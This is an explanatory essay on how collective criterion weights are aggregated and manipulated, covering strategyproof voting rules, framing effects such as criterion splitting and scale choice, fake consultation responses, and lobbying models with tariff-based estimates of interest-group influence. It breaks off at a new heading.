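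In the worst case with four criteria, three of six stakeholders want all the weight on A, and the other three want it all on B, C and D respectively. Putting all the weight on A gives a total overlap of 3. A proportional rule has to return (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), for a total of 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 2. The ratio of the two totals is 1.5. Calling the difference a loss assumes that the first result is better, but it would give three people everything they want and three people nothing, which proportionality exists to prevent.

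The loss of welfare also depends on how one measures it. Suppose 99 stakeholders want (1, 0) and one wants (0.995, 0.005). Every strategyproof and proportional rule returns that one stakeholder's ideal, which differs from the others' by only half a percentage point in each weight. Total overlap is then just below its maximum, but the total l1 distance is 99 times its minimum.

Cembrano and colleagues also introduce a rule called UtilProp that never does worse than the ratio above. It is a moving-phantom rule, and therefore strategyproof. The phantoms leave one at a time, as in the welfare-maximising rule, but phantom k stops at (n − k)/n instead of going on to 1. On every profile, UtilProp gives at least as much total welfare as any other proportional rule in the family, including Independent Markets. The rules compare as follows on four small profiles:

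| Stakeholders' ideals | Average | Independent Markets | Welfare-maximising | UtilProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three in the main example | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Two want (1, 0), one wants (0, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
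| (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Independent Markets and UtilProp differ more in the British example with options A and C. When the officials took an average, one of the four could make C win by putting all the weight on criterion 2. Under either rule, the weights don't change even if two officials do this. If three do it, Independent Markets raises the weight on criterion 2 only from 0.5 to 0.56, and A still wins. UtilProp raises it to 0.75, and C wins. If the three sincerely want all the weight on criterion 2, UtilProp seems much fairer, because it gives three quarters of the group three quarters of the weight. The usual definition of proportionality doesn't require that, since it applies only when each stakeholder wants all the weight on one criterion.

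Decomposability is a stronger condition that applies to all profiles. It requires that the collective weights can be divided into equal shares, one per stakeholder, so that no stakeholder's share goes to a criterion that gets more weight than they wanted. In the main example, giving each criterion one third meets this condition, with each stakeholder's share going to a different criterion. Cembrano and colleagues found a decomposable rule with the same worst-case welfare ratio as UtilProp, so the stronger guarantee need not worsen that ratio.

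It rules out strategyproofness, at least if the rule treats all criteria alike. Suppose two stakeholders' ideal weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any such rule must return one third each. If the first stakeholder instead reports (5/12, 7/24, 7/24), the rule must return those weights, and the distance from the stakeholder's true ideal falls from 0.67 to 0.58.

### Are there better strategyproof rules outside the family?

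For several years, nobody knew whether there were any other reasonable strategyproof rules for three or more criteria, until de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found some in *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024). They take a particular moving-phantom rule and cap every weight at, say, 0.5. If a criterion exceeds the cap, the others share the excess equally. These rules are strategyproof and continuous, and they treat all stakeholders and all criteria alike. But if everybody wants (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a cap of 0.5 changes the result to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

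They also show that other strategyproof rules can't get much closer to the average. For any rule with the properties just listed, some profile produces a result at an l1 distance of at least (m − 1)/m from the average. That is 0.67 for three criteria and 0.83 for six, where the maximum possible distance is 2. A moving-phantom rule already achieves this limit for three criteria, so no other rule with these properties can do better in the worst case.

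Organisations that prefer round numbers face another limit. OPTN's lung weights, for example, were all multiples of 5% before the change in 2026. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies rules whose results must be in whole units. Rounding the result of Independent Markets with standard methods makes the rule manipulable again. If stakeholders can report any fractions but the result must be in whole units, and there are three or more criteria, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every possible result are dictatorships.

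The solution is to make people report in whole units too. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues adapt the moving phantoms to this case by raising them one unit at a time, which keeps the rule strategyproof. The rule then has to favour some criteria when breaking ties, because two stakeholders with opposite wishes can't split a single unit. An organisation that doesn't need round numbers would do better to publish the exact weights.

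### Lotteries, payments and quadratic voting

The simplest strategyproof rule is to draw one stakeholder at random and use that person's weights. A report matters only if the person who made it is drawn, and then honesty is best. This works for any preferences, even if people care only about which option wins. The result never goes against a unanimous preference, and the expected weight on each criterion is the average of the reported weights. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when people rank three or more options, a strategyproof rule that uses chance and never picks an option everyone ranks below another must choose by lottery who decides.

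But stakeholders have to live with the weights that are drawn, not the expected weights. In the main example, criterion 3 would get a weight of either 0.2 or 0.6, and stakeholder 1 would be 0.4 from their ideal on average, compared with 0.33 under Independent Markets. A lottery might be acceptable for small weekly decisions, but it would be very hard to defend for a score that ranks transplant patients for years.

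Unlike the rules so far, rules with payments can take account of how much people have at stake. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, stakeholders state what each possible result is worth to them in money. The organisers choose the result with the highest total value and charge each stakeholder for the loss they impose on the others. Suppose weights V are worth 6 to one stakeholder, and weights U are worth 3 and 2 to two others. V wins by 6 to 5, and the first stakeholder pays 5, the value the others lose. Claiming 100 instead of 6 would change nothing, while claiming 4 would make U win and forfeit the first stakeholder's net gain of 1.

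Participants can easily manipulate the mechanism by colluding. If the two supporters of U each claim 10, U wins by 20 to 6. Neither pays anything, because U would still have won by 10 to 6 without that person's claim. The mechanism also measures stakes by willingness to pay, so a rich hospital would count for more than a poor patient. And the organisers can't simply return the money to participants without risking new incentives to misreport.

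The economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting, in which the cost is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, paid either in money or from an equal budget of credits. Since each extra vote costs more than the last, people who care more should buy more votes, but only up to a point. The rule isn't strictly strategyproof, because the best number of votes also depends on what others are likely to do. People can also lower the cost by splitting their votes. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people who cast one each pay only 10 in total. A hospital could do this by asking its staff to vote, and an individual could do it by registering under ten names.

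### Do the assumptions hold?

The guarantees for moving-phantom rules depend most heavily on the assumption of l1 preferences. On this measure, a stakeholder who wants (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) should be fairly content with (0, 0.45, 0.55), although criterion 1 gets no weight. Brandt and colleagues instead consider stakeholders who judge a result by whichever criterion gets the smallest fraction of the weight they wanted. In the two-stakeholder example above, the first stakeholder wanted (0.8, 0.2, 0) and Independent Markets gave (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so they got only 75% of the weight they wanted on criterion 1. By reporting (0.82, 0.18, 0), they can change the result to (0.62, 0.18, 0.2) and raise their smallest fraction to 77.5%.

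For stakeholders like this, choosing the weights that maximise the product of everyone's minimum fractions avoids the impossibility. That rule is efficient, proportional and strategyproof even against groups. In the example it gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and both stakeholders get at least 83% of what they wanted on every criterion. But the organisers would have to know which kind of preferences people have, and no rule can cover every case. According to a theorem by the economist Lin Zhou, which Brandt and colleagues cite, if people may have any continuous and convex preferences, a strategyproof rule whose results vary in more than one dimension must be a dictatorship.

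Stakeholders who care about the final decision are a more practical worry. Suppose stakeholder 1 in the main example would profit from an option that scores 1 on criterion 2 and 0 elsewhere, and its rival scores 0.4 on every criterion. With a weight of one third on each criterion, the rival wins by 0.4 to 0.33. The misreport of (0.5, 0.5, 0) moved the weights further from stakeholder 1's ideal, but it also raised the weight on criterion 2 to 0.467. The favoured option then wins by 0.467 to 0.4. Collecting the weights before anyone knows the options would reduce this risk, but an organisation that revises its score every few years can't hide who tends to benefit from which criterion.

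The guarantees also apply only to people who act alone. The two stakeholders who got (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) could agree to each report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and Independent Markets would then return those weights. This deal harms nobody because the two are the whole group, but the proof does not rule out deals in larger groups that harm other members.

Fake or duplicate reports are a risk under every rule that counts reports. In the example with two stakeholders for A and one for B, suppose the supporter of B submits three reports. Independent Markets moves from (2/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 3/5), while the welfare-maximising rule flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Proportional rules therefore limit the damage, but the organisers of an open online exercise still need to check who is taking part. They may also want some groups to count for more. Cembrano and colleagues show that moving-phantom rules stay strategyproof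 with unequal influence weights, as long as those weights don't depend on the reports, but people may still misstate which group they belong to.

Finally, participants have to believe that reporting honestly is best for them. In the Cyprus experiment, people still misreported under the median, even though nobody could gain by it. Moving phantoms are harder to follow than a plain median, and few patients or surgeons will check the proof. Organisers could publish a calculator that lets people try out misreports on made-up profiles and see the resulting weights. Someone who tries (1, 0, 0) in the main example and still gets weights of one third each may find that more convincing than a proof.

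## How can the weights be steered without anyone misreporting?

Whoever chooses the criteria, scales and participants can change the collective weights, even under a strategyproof rule. An outsider can also change them by inventing participants.

### Choosing and splitting the criteria

In the British example, stakeholders rated the four swings at 50, 100, 20 and 30, and option A beat C by 85 to 78.5. Suppose an official leaves criterion 4 off the list, perhaps because it is hard to measure. The other three weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12, and C now wins by 87.1 to 82.4. The result changes because A was far better on criterion 4, even though that criterion had only 15% of the weight.

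Adding criteria also tends to reduce the weight of each one, because more of them share the same total. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions. The most important criterion had 40% of the weight on average in decisions with at most five criteria, and 18% in those with more than 15. In three of the cases with long lists, the five to eight least important criteria together had as much weight as the most important one. A group that wants to weaken a dominant criterion can therefore propose a few plausible minor ones.

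Splitting a criterion can raise its total weight if stakeholders don't divide their original score between the parts. If the official divides criterion 2 into two halves, a consistent stakeholder who gave it 100 should give each half 50. But if stakeholders give each half 80, the two halves together have 62% of the weight. If each option scores the same on both halves, C then wins by 83.5 to 82.7.

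People do tend to give a concern more total weight when it is split into parts. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) was an early study of this bias, and Marttunen and colleagues found it in all five experiments they reviewed. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested whether instruction and training could prevent it, using a real decision about regulating a lake and river. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a concern grew in proportion to the number of parts. The residents are the better guide to a public exercise, particularly since some of the students apparently treated the task as a calculation in which they had to minimise the bias.

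The effect can reverse when people first weight broad headings and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. Suppose one heading has two parts, another has five, and all seven matter equally. The headings should get 2/7 and 5/7. If people give them half each, every part of the short heading gets 0.25 and every part of the long one 0.10. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that Marttunen and colleagues examined, the parts of the shortest heading had a higher average weight than those of the longest. That difference may be justified, since a single item such as cost may matter more than one of five ecological indicators. But *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) also found, in an experiment, that dividing a criterion can raise or lower its weight. An official who knows this can choose the layout that favours the result they want.

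One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea to estimate and correct the distortion. Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency towards equal weights, with the lowest weight on a main heading averaging 0.15 and the highest 0.43. That counts against a strong version of the explanation, but people who adjust too little could still end up with quite unequal weights. Splitting has a similar effect on choices between gambles. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an online experiment with real payoffs in which splitting an event where one option did better raised the share of people choosing that option by about 19.5 percentage points.

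### Scales, wording and the choice of rule

Suppose criterion 4 is the number of new jobs, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Option A creates 1,000 jobs and C creates 300, so they score 100 and 30. If an official extends the scale to 5,000, the scores drop to 20 and 6, and with the same weights C wins by 74.9 to 73. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that, in general, the ranking depends on the scales when the weights stay constant. A stretched scale also helped produce the 81% weight for proximity in OPTN's old lung policy.

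Stakeholders who see the new scale before they answer could undo the change by giving jobs five times as much weight relative to everything else. Experiments have found that people usually adjust too little. Here, C wins unless stakeholders raise their rating for jobs from 30 to at least 58. Marttunen and colleagues mention a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder valued one point of public acceptance on a ten-point scale seven times as much as 117 million euros of investment. The stakeholder may have meant it, but was more likely thinking about public acceptance in general.

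The name of a criterion can have a similar effect. If a dismissive label leads people to rate criterion 4 at 10 instead of 30, C wins by 83.9 to 83.3. In the cases Marttunen and colleagues analysed, environmental concerns had an average weight of 0.38, against 0.22 for economic ones. This may be because environmental aims sound more virtuous, but the weights may well be sincere, since few of the participants would have had to pay the costs. An older experiment on pollution control is more convincing evidence that the choice of measure matters, because people gave too much weight to emission levels compared with the illness that emissions cause.

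An official can also wait for the reports and then choose the rule. In the main example with three stakeholders, criterion 3 gets a weight of 0.33 under the average and 0.25 under the rescaled median. An option that scores 1 on criterion 3 and 0 elsewhere would therefore beat an option that scores 0.3 on everything if the official chose the average, but lose to it if the official chose the median. Restricting the official to strategyproof rules doesn't fully solve this, because the proofs apply to a rule that is fixed before anyone reports. Choosing between two strategyproof rules based on the reports in effect creates a third rule, which may not be strategyproof.

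### Deciding who counts

Suppose 60 hospital staff, 10 procurement staff and 30 patients take part in an exercise on transplant weights. On average, the hospital staff want distance to have a weight of 0.2, the procurement staff want 0.5 and the patients want 0.1. Of the people the score affects, 4% are hospital staff, 1% are procurement staff and 95% are patients.

| How the organisers count the reports | Weight on distance |
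|---|---|
| Every participant equally | 0.20 |
| The three groups equally | 0.27 |
| In proportion to the affected population | 0.11 |
| Two groups equally, professionals and patients | 0.17 |
| Four groups equally, with procurement staff split into two regions | 0.33 |

The highest weight is three times the lowest, even though nobody changed an answer. Each row has a respectable argument for it. In 2020, OPTN published both a pooled and an equal-groups result, so readers could at least see that the count mattered.

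Organisers can still influence the result when they reweight responses to match the population, because they have to define that population, for example by deciding whether it includes future patients or the taxpayers who fund transplants. Reweighting also can't correct for who replied within each group. If half of the affected patients are waiting for an organ but only three of the 30 who took part are, reweighting would give those three about half of the total influence.

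*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes public control of AI development, has the same problem. It suggests deciding each group's influence democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. That would make the decision visible, but somebody would still have to choose the first council.

### Baum on good and bad manipulation

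In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that this circularity is unavoidable. Designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't settle these questions by appealing to society's collective values, because the answers determine what those values are. Baum writes about AI systems that would follow society's combined values, but the analysis applies to any collective weights.

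Designers can abuse this power crudely, by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions or drawing groups the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Baum also describes a method that is harder to detect. A designer lists the defensible options, picks the one that will produce the result they want, and then cites the respectable argument for it. Designers can use this method on all five rows of the table.

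Outsiders can hack the system or deceive its designers. They can also change who takes part, through violence, economic pressure or telling opponents the wrong voting day. Or they can change what people value, through propaganda and forced assimilation. Baum's most extreme example is an actor who kills everyone with rival values. An AI system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the killer's values without breaking its rule.

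Baum defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. This includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, so some manipulation must be good. Baum offers three possible grounds for judging it: whether the existing collective process supports it (as when a law forbids killing), whether it improves the choice of who participates, how their values are measured or how those values are combined, and whether it is good according to an independent ethical theory.

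The second ground works well for simple cases. In 2020 a member of OPTN's lung committee encouraged several patients from one region to take part. Even if that person hoped for particular weights, including more of the people whose lives depend on the score was an improvement. A hospital manager who urged a hundred staff to respond would be doing much the same, with less justification. But this judgement assumes a view of who should count, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. Baum accepts that the standard has to come from outside the collective process, and suggests a hybrid in which people's combined values decide only within limits set by some other ethical theory.

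### False participants

The British government's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which received 118,756 responses, is a clear recent case. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the health department identified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as coming from bots. Four in five valid respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting every response would have reduced support to about a fifth at most.

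Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a blog report on the same study, says that the suspect responses contained no written text and that all but two answered only three questions. Over 99.9% of the suspect responses opposed the restrictions. Headlines such as Bowthorpe's (2026) *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* attributed them to AI, but the bots were crude, and a simple script can answer three tick-box questions without AI. The department excluded the responses and the ban went ahead. The researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, could not check the department's classification or find out who was responsible.

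In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that a consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the letters. That is alarming, but five replies are too few to show what share of the comments was fake. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign.

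A manipulator can sometimes inflate a count without inventing people. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's consultation website, could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, raising one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. The press had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants, when the true number was just over 164,000.

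Organised comments can come from real people who agree with them. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation used wording from an industry campaign, but those people may well have agreed with it. Genuine responses can also be wrongly suspected of being fake. Génération Sans Tabac, in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, accuses the company of generating responses automatically. The Critic replies that 18,480 responses are unremarkable for a tax affecting tens of millions of people, since an EU consultation on changing the clocks drew 4.6 million. The number of responses can't show whether they were generated automatically.

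Most consultations only ask for opinions, and officials can ignore the totals. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A weighting exercise is more vulnerable to fake reports because the number of reports directly affects the result. Suppose 196 people give a criterion an average weight of 10%. Adding 25 fake reports that put all their weight on that criterion would double its average.

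When six groups count equally, a manipulator does best to add fake reports to the smallest group. If that group has eight members and every group wants a weight of 10%, 16 fake reports are enough to double the collective weight from 10% to 20%. But no number of fakes in that group can raise it above 25%, because the group has only a sixth of the influence.

### Could a rule make duplicates useless?

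A rule can reward neither duplicate reports nor abstention only if it ignores how many people are on each side. Suppose some stakeholders want all the weight on criterion 1, others want it all on criterion 2, and the rule treats every report alike. If an extra report for criterion 2 raised its weight, supporters could gain by submitting duplicates, and if it lowered the weight, a supporter would do better by not reporting. The extra report must therefore have no effect on the weight.

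The same applies to criterion 1. As long as each side has at least one supporter, 99 supporters against 1 has to give the same result as 1 against 99. No proportional rule meets this requirement. Choosing one report at random doesn't either, because ten copies have ten chances of being drawn.

Some rules resist duplicates. With two criteria, the organisers can fix a default weight in advance and take the median of three numbers: the lowest report, the highest report and the default. Extra reports can only widen the range between the lowest and the highest, so they either leave the result unchanged or move it towards the default, never closer to what an honest participant wants. But a single participant on the other side of the default can hold everyone else to it, which gives a great deal of power to whoever sets it. If the default is 0.4, 99 people want 0.8 and one wants 0.2, the result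 is 0.4.

Organisers who want the number of participants to affect the weights therefore have to check identities. According to Baum, such checks would not be enough if AI systems ever gained standing of their own, because someone could copy the software onto new hardware in bulk and every copy might be a legitimate participant.

### Defences and their limits

The organisers can publish the criteria, scales, questions, groups and rule before anyone reports, so that they can't later pick the rule that gives the result they like. This helps less when the designers can already guess the answers, which is common when professional bodies take part in every revision. The plan should also sometimes change, as when OPTN switched from one-year to five-year survival, with good reason, after participants said they cared about the longer term. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes but publish the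 weights with and without them.

If the organisers publish the results under several rules and ways of counting, readers can see how much those choices matter. But each interest group can then campaign for the result it prefers, so the organisers should announce beforehand which version will count.

Sensitivity analysis tests whether the decision survives small changes, but it can miss the changes that matter. In the British example, option A stays ahead if an analyst moves 0.05 of weight from any criterion to any other. An official could truthfully call the decision robust, even though dropping criterion 4, splitting criterion 2 or stretching a scale can reverse it. A better test would also vary the list of criteria and the scales. The organisers could also ask for weights both on a single list and by heading first, then investigate large differences, because splitting a concern tends to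 raise its weight on a single list, while headings that cover many criteria tend to get too little weight when people weight headings first.

Identity checks would have stopped the vaping bots. The air quality agency in California is considering a secure portal for comments. Such checks can discourage people who are ill, busy or worried about privacy, and someone using a stolen identity may pass them. They also don't stop a campaign from recruiting thousands of real supporters. Choosing participants by lot would make both fake identities and mass recruitment less useful, though people could still misreport their age or background to improve their chances of being chosen.

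## How do lobbying and capture change whose interests count?

A group can gain influence without inventing participants by winning over the officials who set the weights. Those officials can consult everyone and count every report, yet still give some stakeholders more weight than others. Economists have modelled how this happens, and some have tried to estimate from actual policies how much weight each group receives. Most of their evidence concerns tariffs, because trade creates winners and losers within a country (Ossa and Redding, *The Economics of Tariffs*, 2026) and governments publish tariff rates.

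### Why small groups organise more easily

Suppose a new rule would earn ten firms $1 million each and cost 20 million consumers $1 each. In total, the consumers would lose twice as much as the firms would gain. If a campaign for the rule costs $500,000, any one firm would profit by paying for it alone. An equally expensive campaign against it would save consumers $20 million, but no consumer has a reason to contribute more than a dollar, and each would rather let the others pay.

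*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that people who benefit from a campaign whether or not they contribute are tempted to free-ride, and that the temptation grows as each person's share of the benefit shrinks. Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson thought they usually need to offer something that only members get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that exists for other reasons. In transplantation, surgeons and hospitals already have professional bodies, while patients on a waiting list are ill and hope to leave it soon.

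The size of the largest member matters too, because a firm with enough at stake may lobby whatever the others do. Bombardini models lobbying as a decision made by individual firms rather than whole industries, and finds that industries with more unequal firm sizes get more protection from imports.

In 1971 George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation. Industries want things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies and limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier loads where farmers owned many trucks, and to set tighter limits where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from trucks.

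Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that politicians rarely give an industry everything it wants, because they lose support when prices rise. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and consumers buy 10 − p units at a price of p. The industry's profit is p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 5. Consumers' gain, the total they would have paid beyond what they were charged, is (10 − p)²/2. If politicians count consumers' gains half as much as profits, they choose a price of 3.33. Profit is 11% below its maximum, while consumers gain 78% more than at a price of 5. A small price cut from the industry's ideal reduces its profit by almost nothing, so even a weakly represented group usually gets something.

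### How contributions become influence weights

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman gave the theory a precise form in 1994. In their model, the government cares about the political contributions it receives and about the total welfare of the population:

G = C + a·W

C is total contributions, W is everyone's total welfare, and a is how much the government values a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. Some groups are organised, and only they can contribute.

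Each organised group tells the government how much it would pay for every possible policy. Grossman and Helpman assume that these offers are truthful, meaning that if one policy is worth $10 more to the group than another, the group offers $10 more for it. A group's contribution is then its welfare minus a fixed amount that it keeps for itself. Substituting this into the government's objective gives

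G = (1 + a) × (welfare of organised groups) + a × (welfare of unorganised groups) − a constant

The government therefore acts as if the influence weight were 1 + a for organised groups and a for unorganised groups. An organised group's welfare counts once through its contributions and a times through total welfare.

Suppose a policy would bring an organised group a gain of 10 and cost everyone else 12. If *a* is 1, the gain counts as 20 and the loss as 12, so the government adopts the policy. Total welfare falls by 2, so the group has to pay the government at least 2 and keeps at most 8. If *a* is 50, the gain counts as 510 and the loss as 600. The group would have to pay 100 for a policy worth 10 to it, so it gives up.

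In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) question the assumption of truthful offers. They see no obvious reason for groups to bid this way, and point out that without the assumption the model has a range of possible outcomes. But the policy doesn't depend on this form of bidding. In *Protection for Sale* (1999), Goldberg and Maggi derive the same policy from a bargain in which the government and the lobbies maximise their joint gains and then divide them.

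If the people who would lose 12 are organised too, their loss also counts 1 + a times. When a is 1, the policy's gain counts as 20 and its loss as 24, so the government rejects it, as it would without lobbying. But the losers may still have to pay 8 to stop the policy, because the winners would offer up to 10 for it and it lowers total welfare by only 2.

Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, write the influence weights so that they average 1 across the population. If s is the share of people who belong to organised groups, the weights are (1 + a)/(a + s) for them and a/(a + s) for everyone else. With a equal to 1, this gives:

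| Share of people in organised groups | Influence weight if organised | Influence weight if not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – |

As more people organise, the advantage an organised person has over the average person shrinks and eventually disappears, while those still left out do worse and worse. A consultation that includes nearly every group may therefore be hardest on the few it misses.

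### The puzzle of the small estimates

For tariffs, the model leads to a formula that economists can test:

t/(1 + t) = (I − s)/(a + s) × z/e

Here t is the tariff on a product, I is 1 if its industry is organised and 0 if not, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports react to the price. Organised industries get protection, and they get more when their output is large compared with imports, because producers gain on everything they sell. They get less when imports react strongly to the price, because the tariff then does more damage to the economy. For unorganised industries, the formula gives a negative tariff, or import subsidy.

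Goldberg and Maggi tested the formula using 1983 data on 107 American manufacturing industries. They used barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties, because governments negotiate tariffs with each other and the model describes a government acting alone. They treated an industry as organised if its campaign contributions exceeded a threshold. The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model. But they estimated in the working paper (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997) that the government valued welfare 50 to 88 times as much as contributions, so the influence weight of organised groups was only about 1.01 to 1.02 times that of unorganised ones.

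This is hard to believe, because it means the government would demand at least $50 in contributions for every dollar of harm to the public. Companies would hardly bother to lobby at that price. Goldberg and Maggi attribute this result to low US trade barriers. On average, only 13% of an industry's imports faced one of the barriers they studied, and the model can account for so little protection only if the government cares a great deal about welfare. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

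Low barriers may instead reflect opposing lobbies offsetting each other. Steel producers want tariffs on steel, while car makers, who buy steel, want none. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, note that even a government willing to change policy for small contributions might therefore end up with free trade. Accounting for industries that buy from each other lowers their estimate of *a* from 54 to 21 for the United States and from 1.75 to 1.01 for Bangladesh. At 1.01, producers' profits count about twice as much as other people's welfare. Their model assumes that every industry is organised, which is convenient because few countries publish contributions, but questionable for the poorest countries in the sample.

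The estimates also depend on how finely researchers divide the economy. Governments set tariffs on individual products, but most studies had production data only for whole industries. In *Protection for sale without aggregation bias* (2026), Solleder, Silvy and Olarreaga estimate production for each product and find that the average weight on welfare in 142 countries falls by 77%. The weight runs from 0 to 1, and many earlier estimates were close to 1. For example, a fall of 77% from 0.98 would leave the weight at about 0.23, and organised groups would count more than four times as much as others, though the fall differs between countries. The product-level production figures are themselves estimates, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

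Better data can't help if the test is weak. Imai and colleagues point out that Goldberg and Maggi used contributions only to decide which industries were organised, so the amounts paid had no direct effect on the estimate of a. They mention a study by Kee, Olarreaga and Silva that compared the amounts foreign lobbies paid for lower US tariffs with the tariff revenue the government lost. It found that the government valued contributions about five times as much as welfare. In the model, this means a is 0.2 and organised groups count six times as much as others.

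Imai and colleagues also simulated an economy in which nobody buys protection. Organised industries got a quota whenever imports exceeded a fixed level, while unorganised ones got none, perhaps because they couldn't overcome free-riding. Applying the standard method to these simulated data produced results that seemed to support Grossman and Helpman's model. Ethier (2006), in *Selling 'Protection for Sale'*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model of governments that favour producers without harming consumers too much. He adds that researchers had not checked the most distinctive predictions of Grossman and Helpman's model, that governments subsidise imports that compete with unorganised industries and tax those industries' exports.

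Not every correction raises the estimated influence of lobbies. Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2005), in *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing*, account for quotas, which may bring the government little revenue, unlike tariffs. They get a more realistic estimate of how many people belong to organised groups, but their estimate of the weight on welfare is still high. The criticisms together make the figure of 1.01 to 1.02 very doubtful, but they don't establish a better one.

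### Inferring influence from tariffs

Adão and colleagues work out how imports of each product affect the earnings of people in different industries and states, then find the influence weights that best explain the tariffs the United States charged in 2017. They do this without assuming any particular kind of lobbying. For example, a government that sets a high tariff on a product that competes with clothing makers appears to give a lot of weight to people who work in clothing. The data cover about 71,700 combinations of product and country of origin.

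According to *Which Sectors Have Benefited from Tariffs?* (2026), Chicago Booth Review's summary of the June 2026 version of the study, a dollar earned in clothing, metals or vehicles counted 140% more than the US average. Differences between states were much smaller. Florida, Vermont and Wyoming had the highest weights, at 7% above the average. Without the part of the tariffs that favours some groups over others, people at the 90th percentile of the gains would have earned $538 less and those at the 99th percentile $2,861 less, while those at the 10th percentile would have earned $621 more.

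In the July 2025 version, Adão and colleagues also compared the weights with spending on trade lobbying. People in the five industries that spent the most per worker counted about 1.9 times as much as everyone else, and this difference explained about a fifth of the variation in the weights. Living in a swing state, where presidential elections are close, made no clear difference.

The estimates of how much more organised groups count now cover a wide range:

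| Source | Value of welfare relative to contributions (a) | Influence of organised groups relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Maggi, US in 1983 | 50 to 88 | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| Gawande and colleagues, US, with rival lobbies | 21 | 1.05 |
| Adão and colleagues, US in 2017 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Kee, Olarreaga and Silva, foreign lobbies in the US | 0.2 | 6 |

The figure of 1.9 seems the most useful, because it comes from detailed data and a model whose predictions fitted the changes in earnings after the US raised tariffs in 2018. But it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the difference. Clothing makers may lobby because they face heavy competition from imports, and politicians may protect them because their workers would struggle to find other jobs. The vehicle industry has one of the highest influence weights but isn't among the five that lobbied most. The method also can't predict how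 the weights would change under a new rule, such as a cap on campaign contributions. US tariffs have also changed a great deal since 2017.

Governments seem to give some weight to the interests of foreigners, who have no vote. In *A World Trading System For Whom?* (2026), Adão, Becko and colleagues apply a similar approach to tariffs around the world and find that, on average, countries value a transfer to foreigners 25% less than one to their own residents. Countries that give foreigners more weight also tend to receive more weight in return, which suggests that the power to retaliate can partly substitute for a vote.

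### Influence without payment

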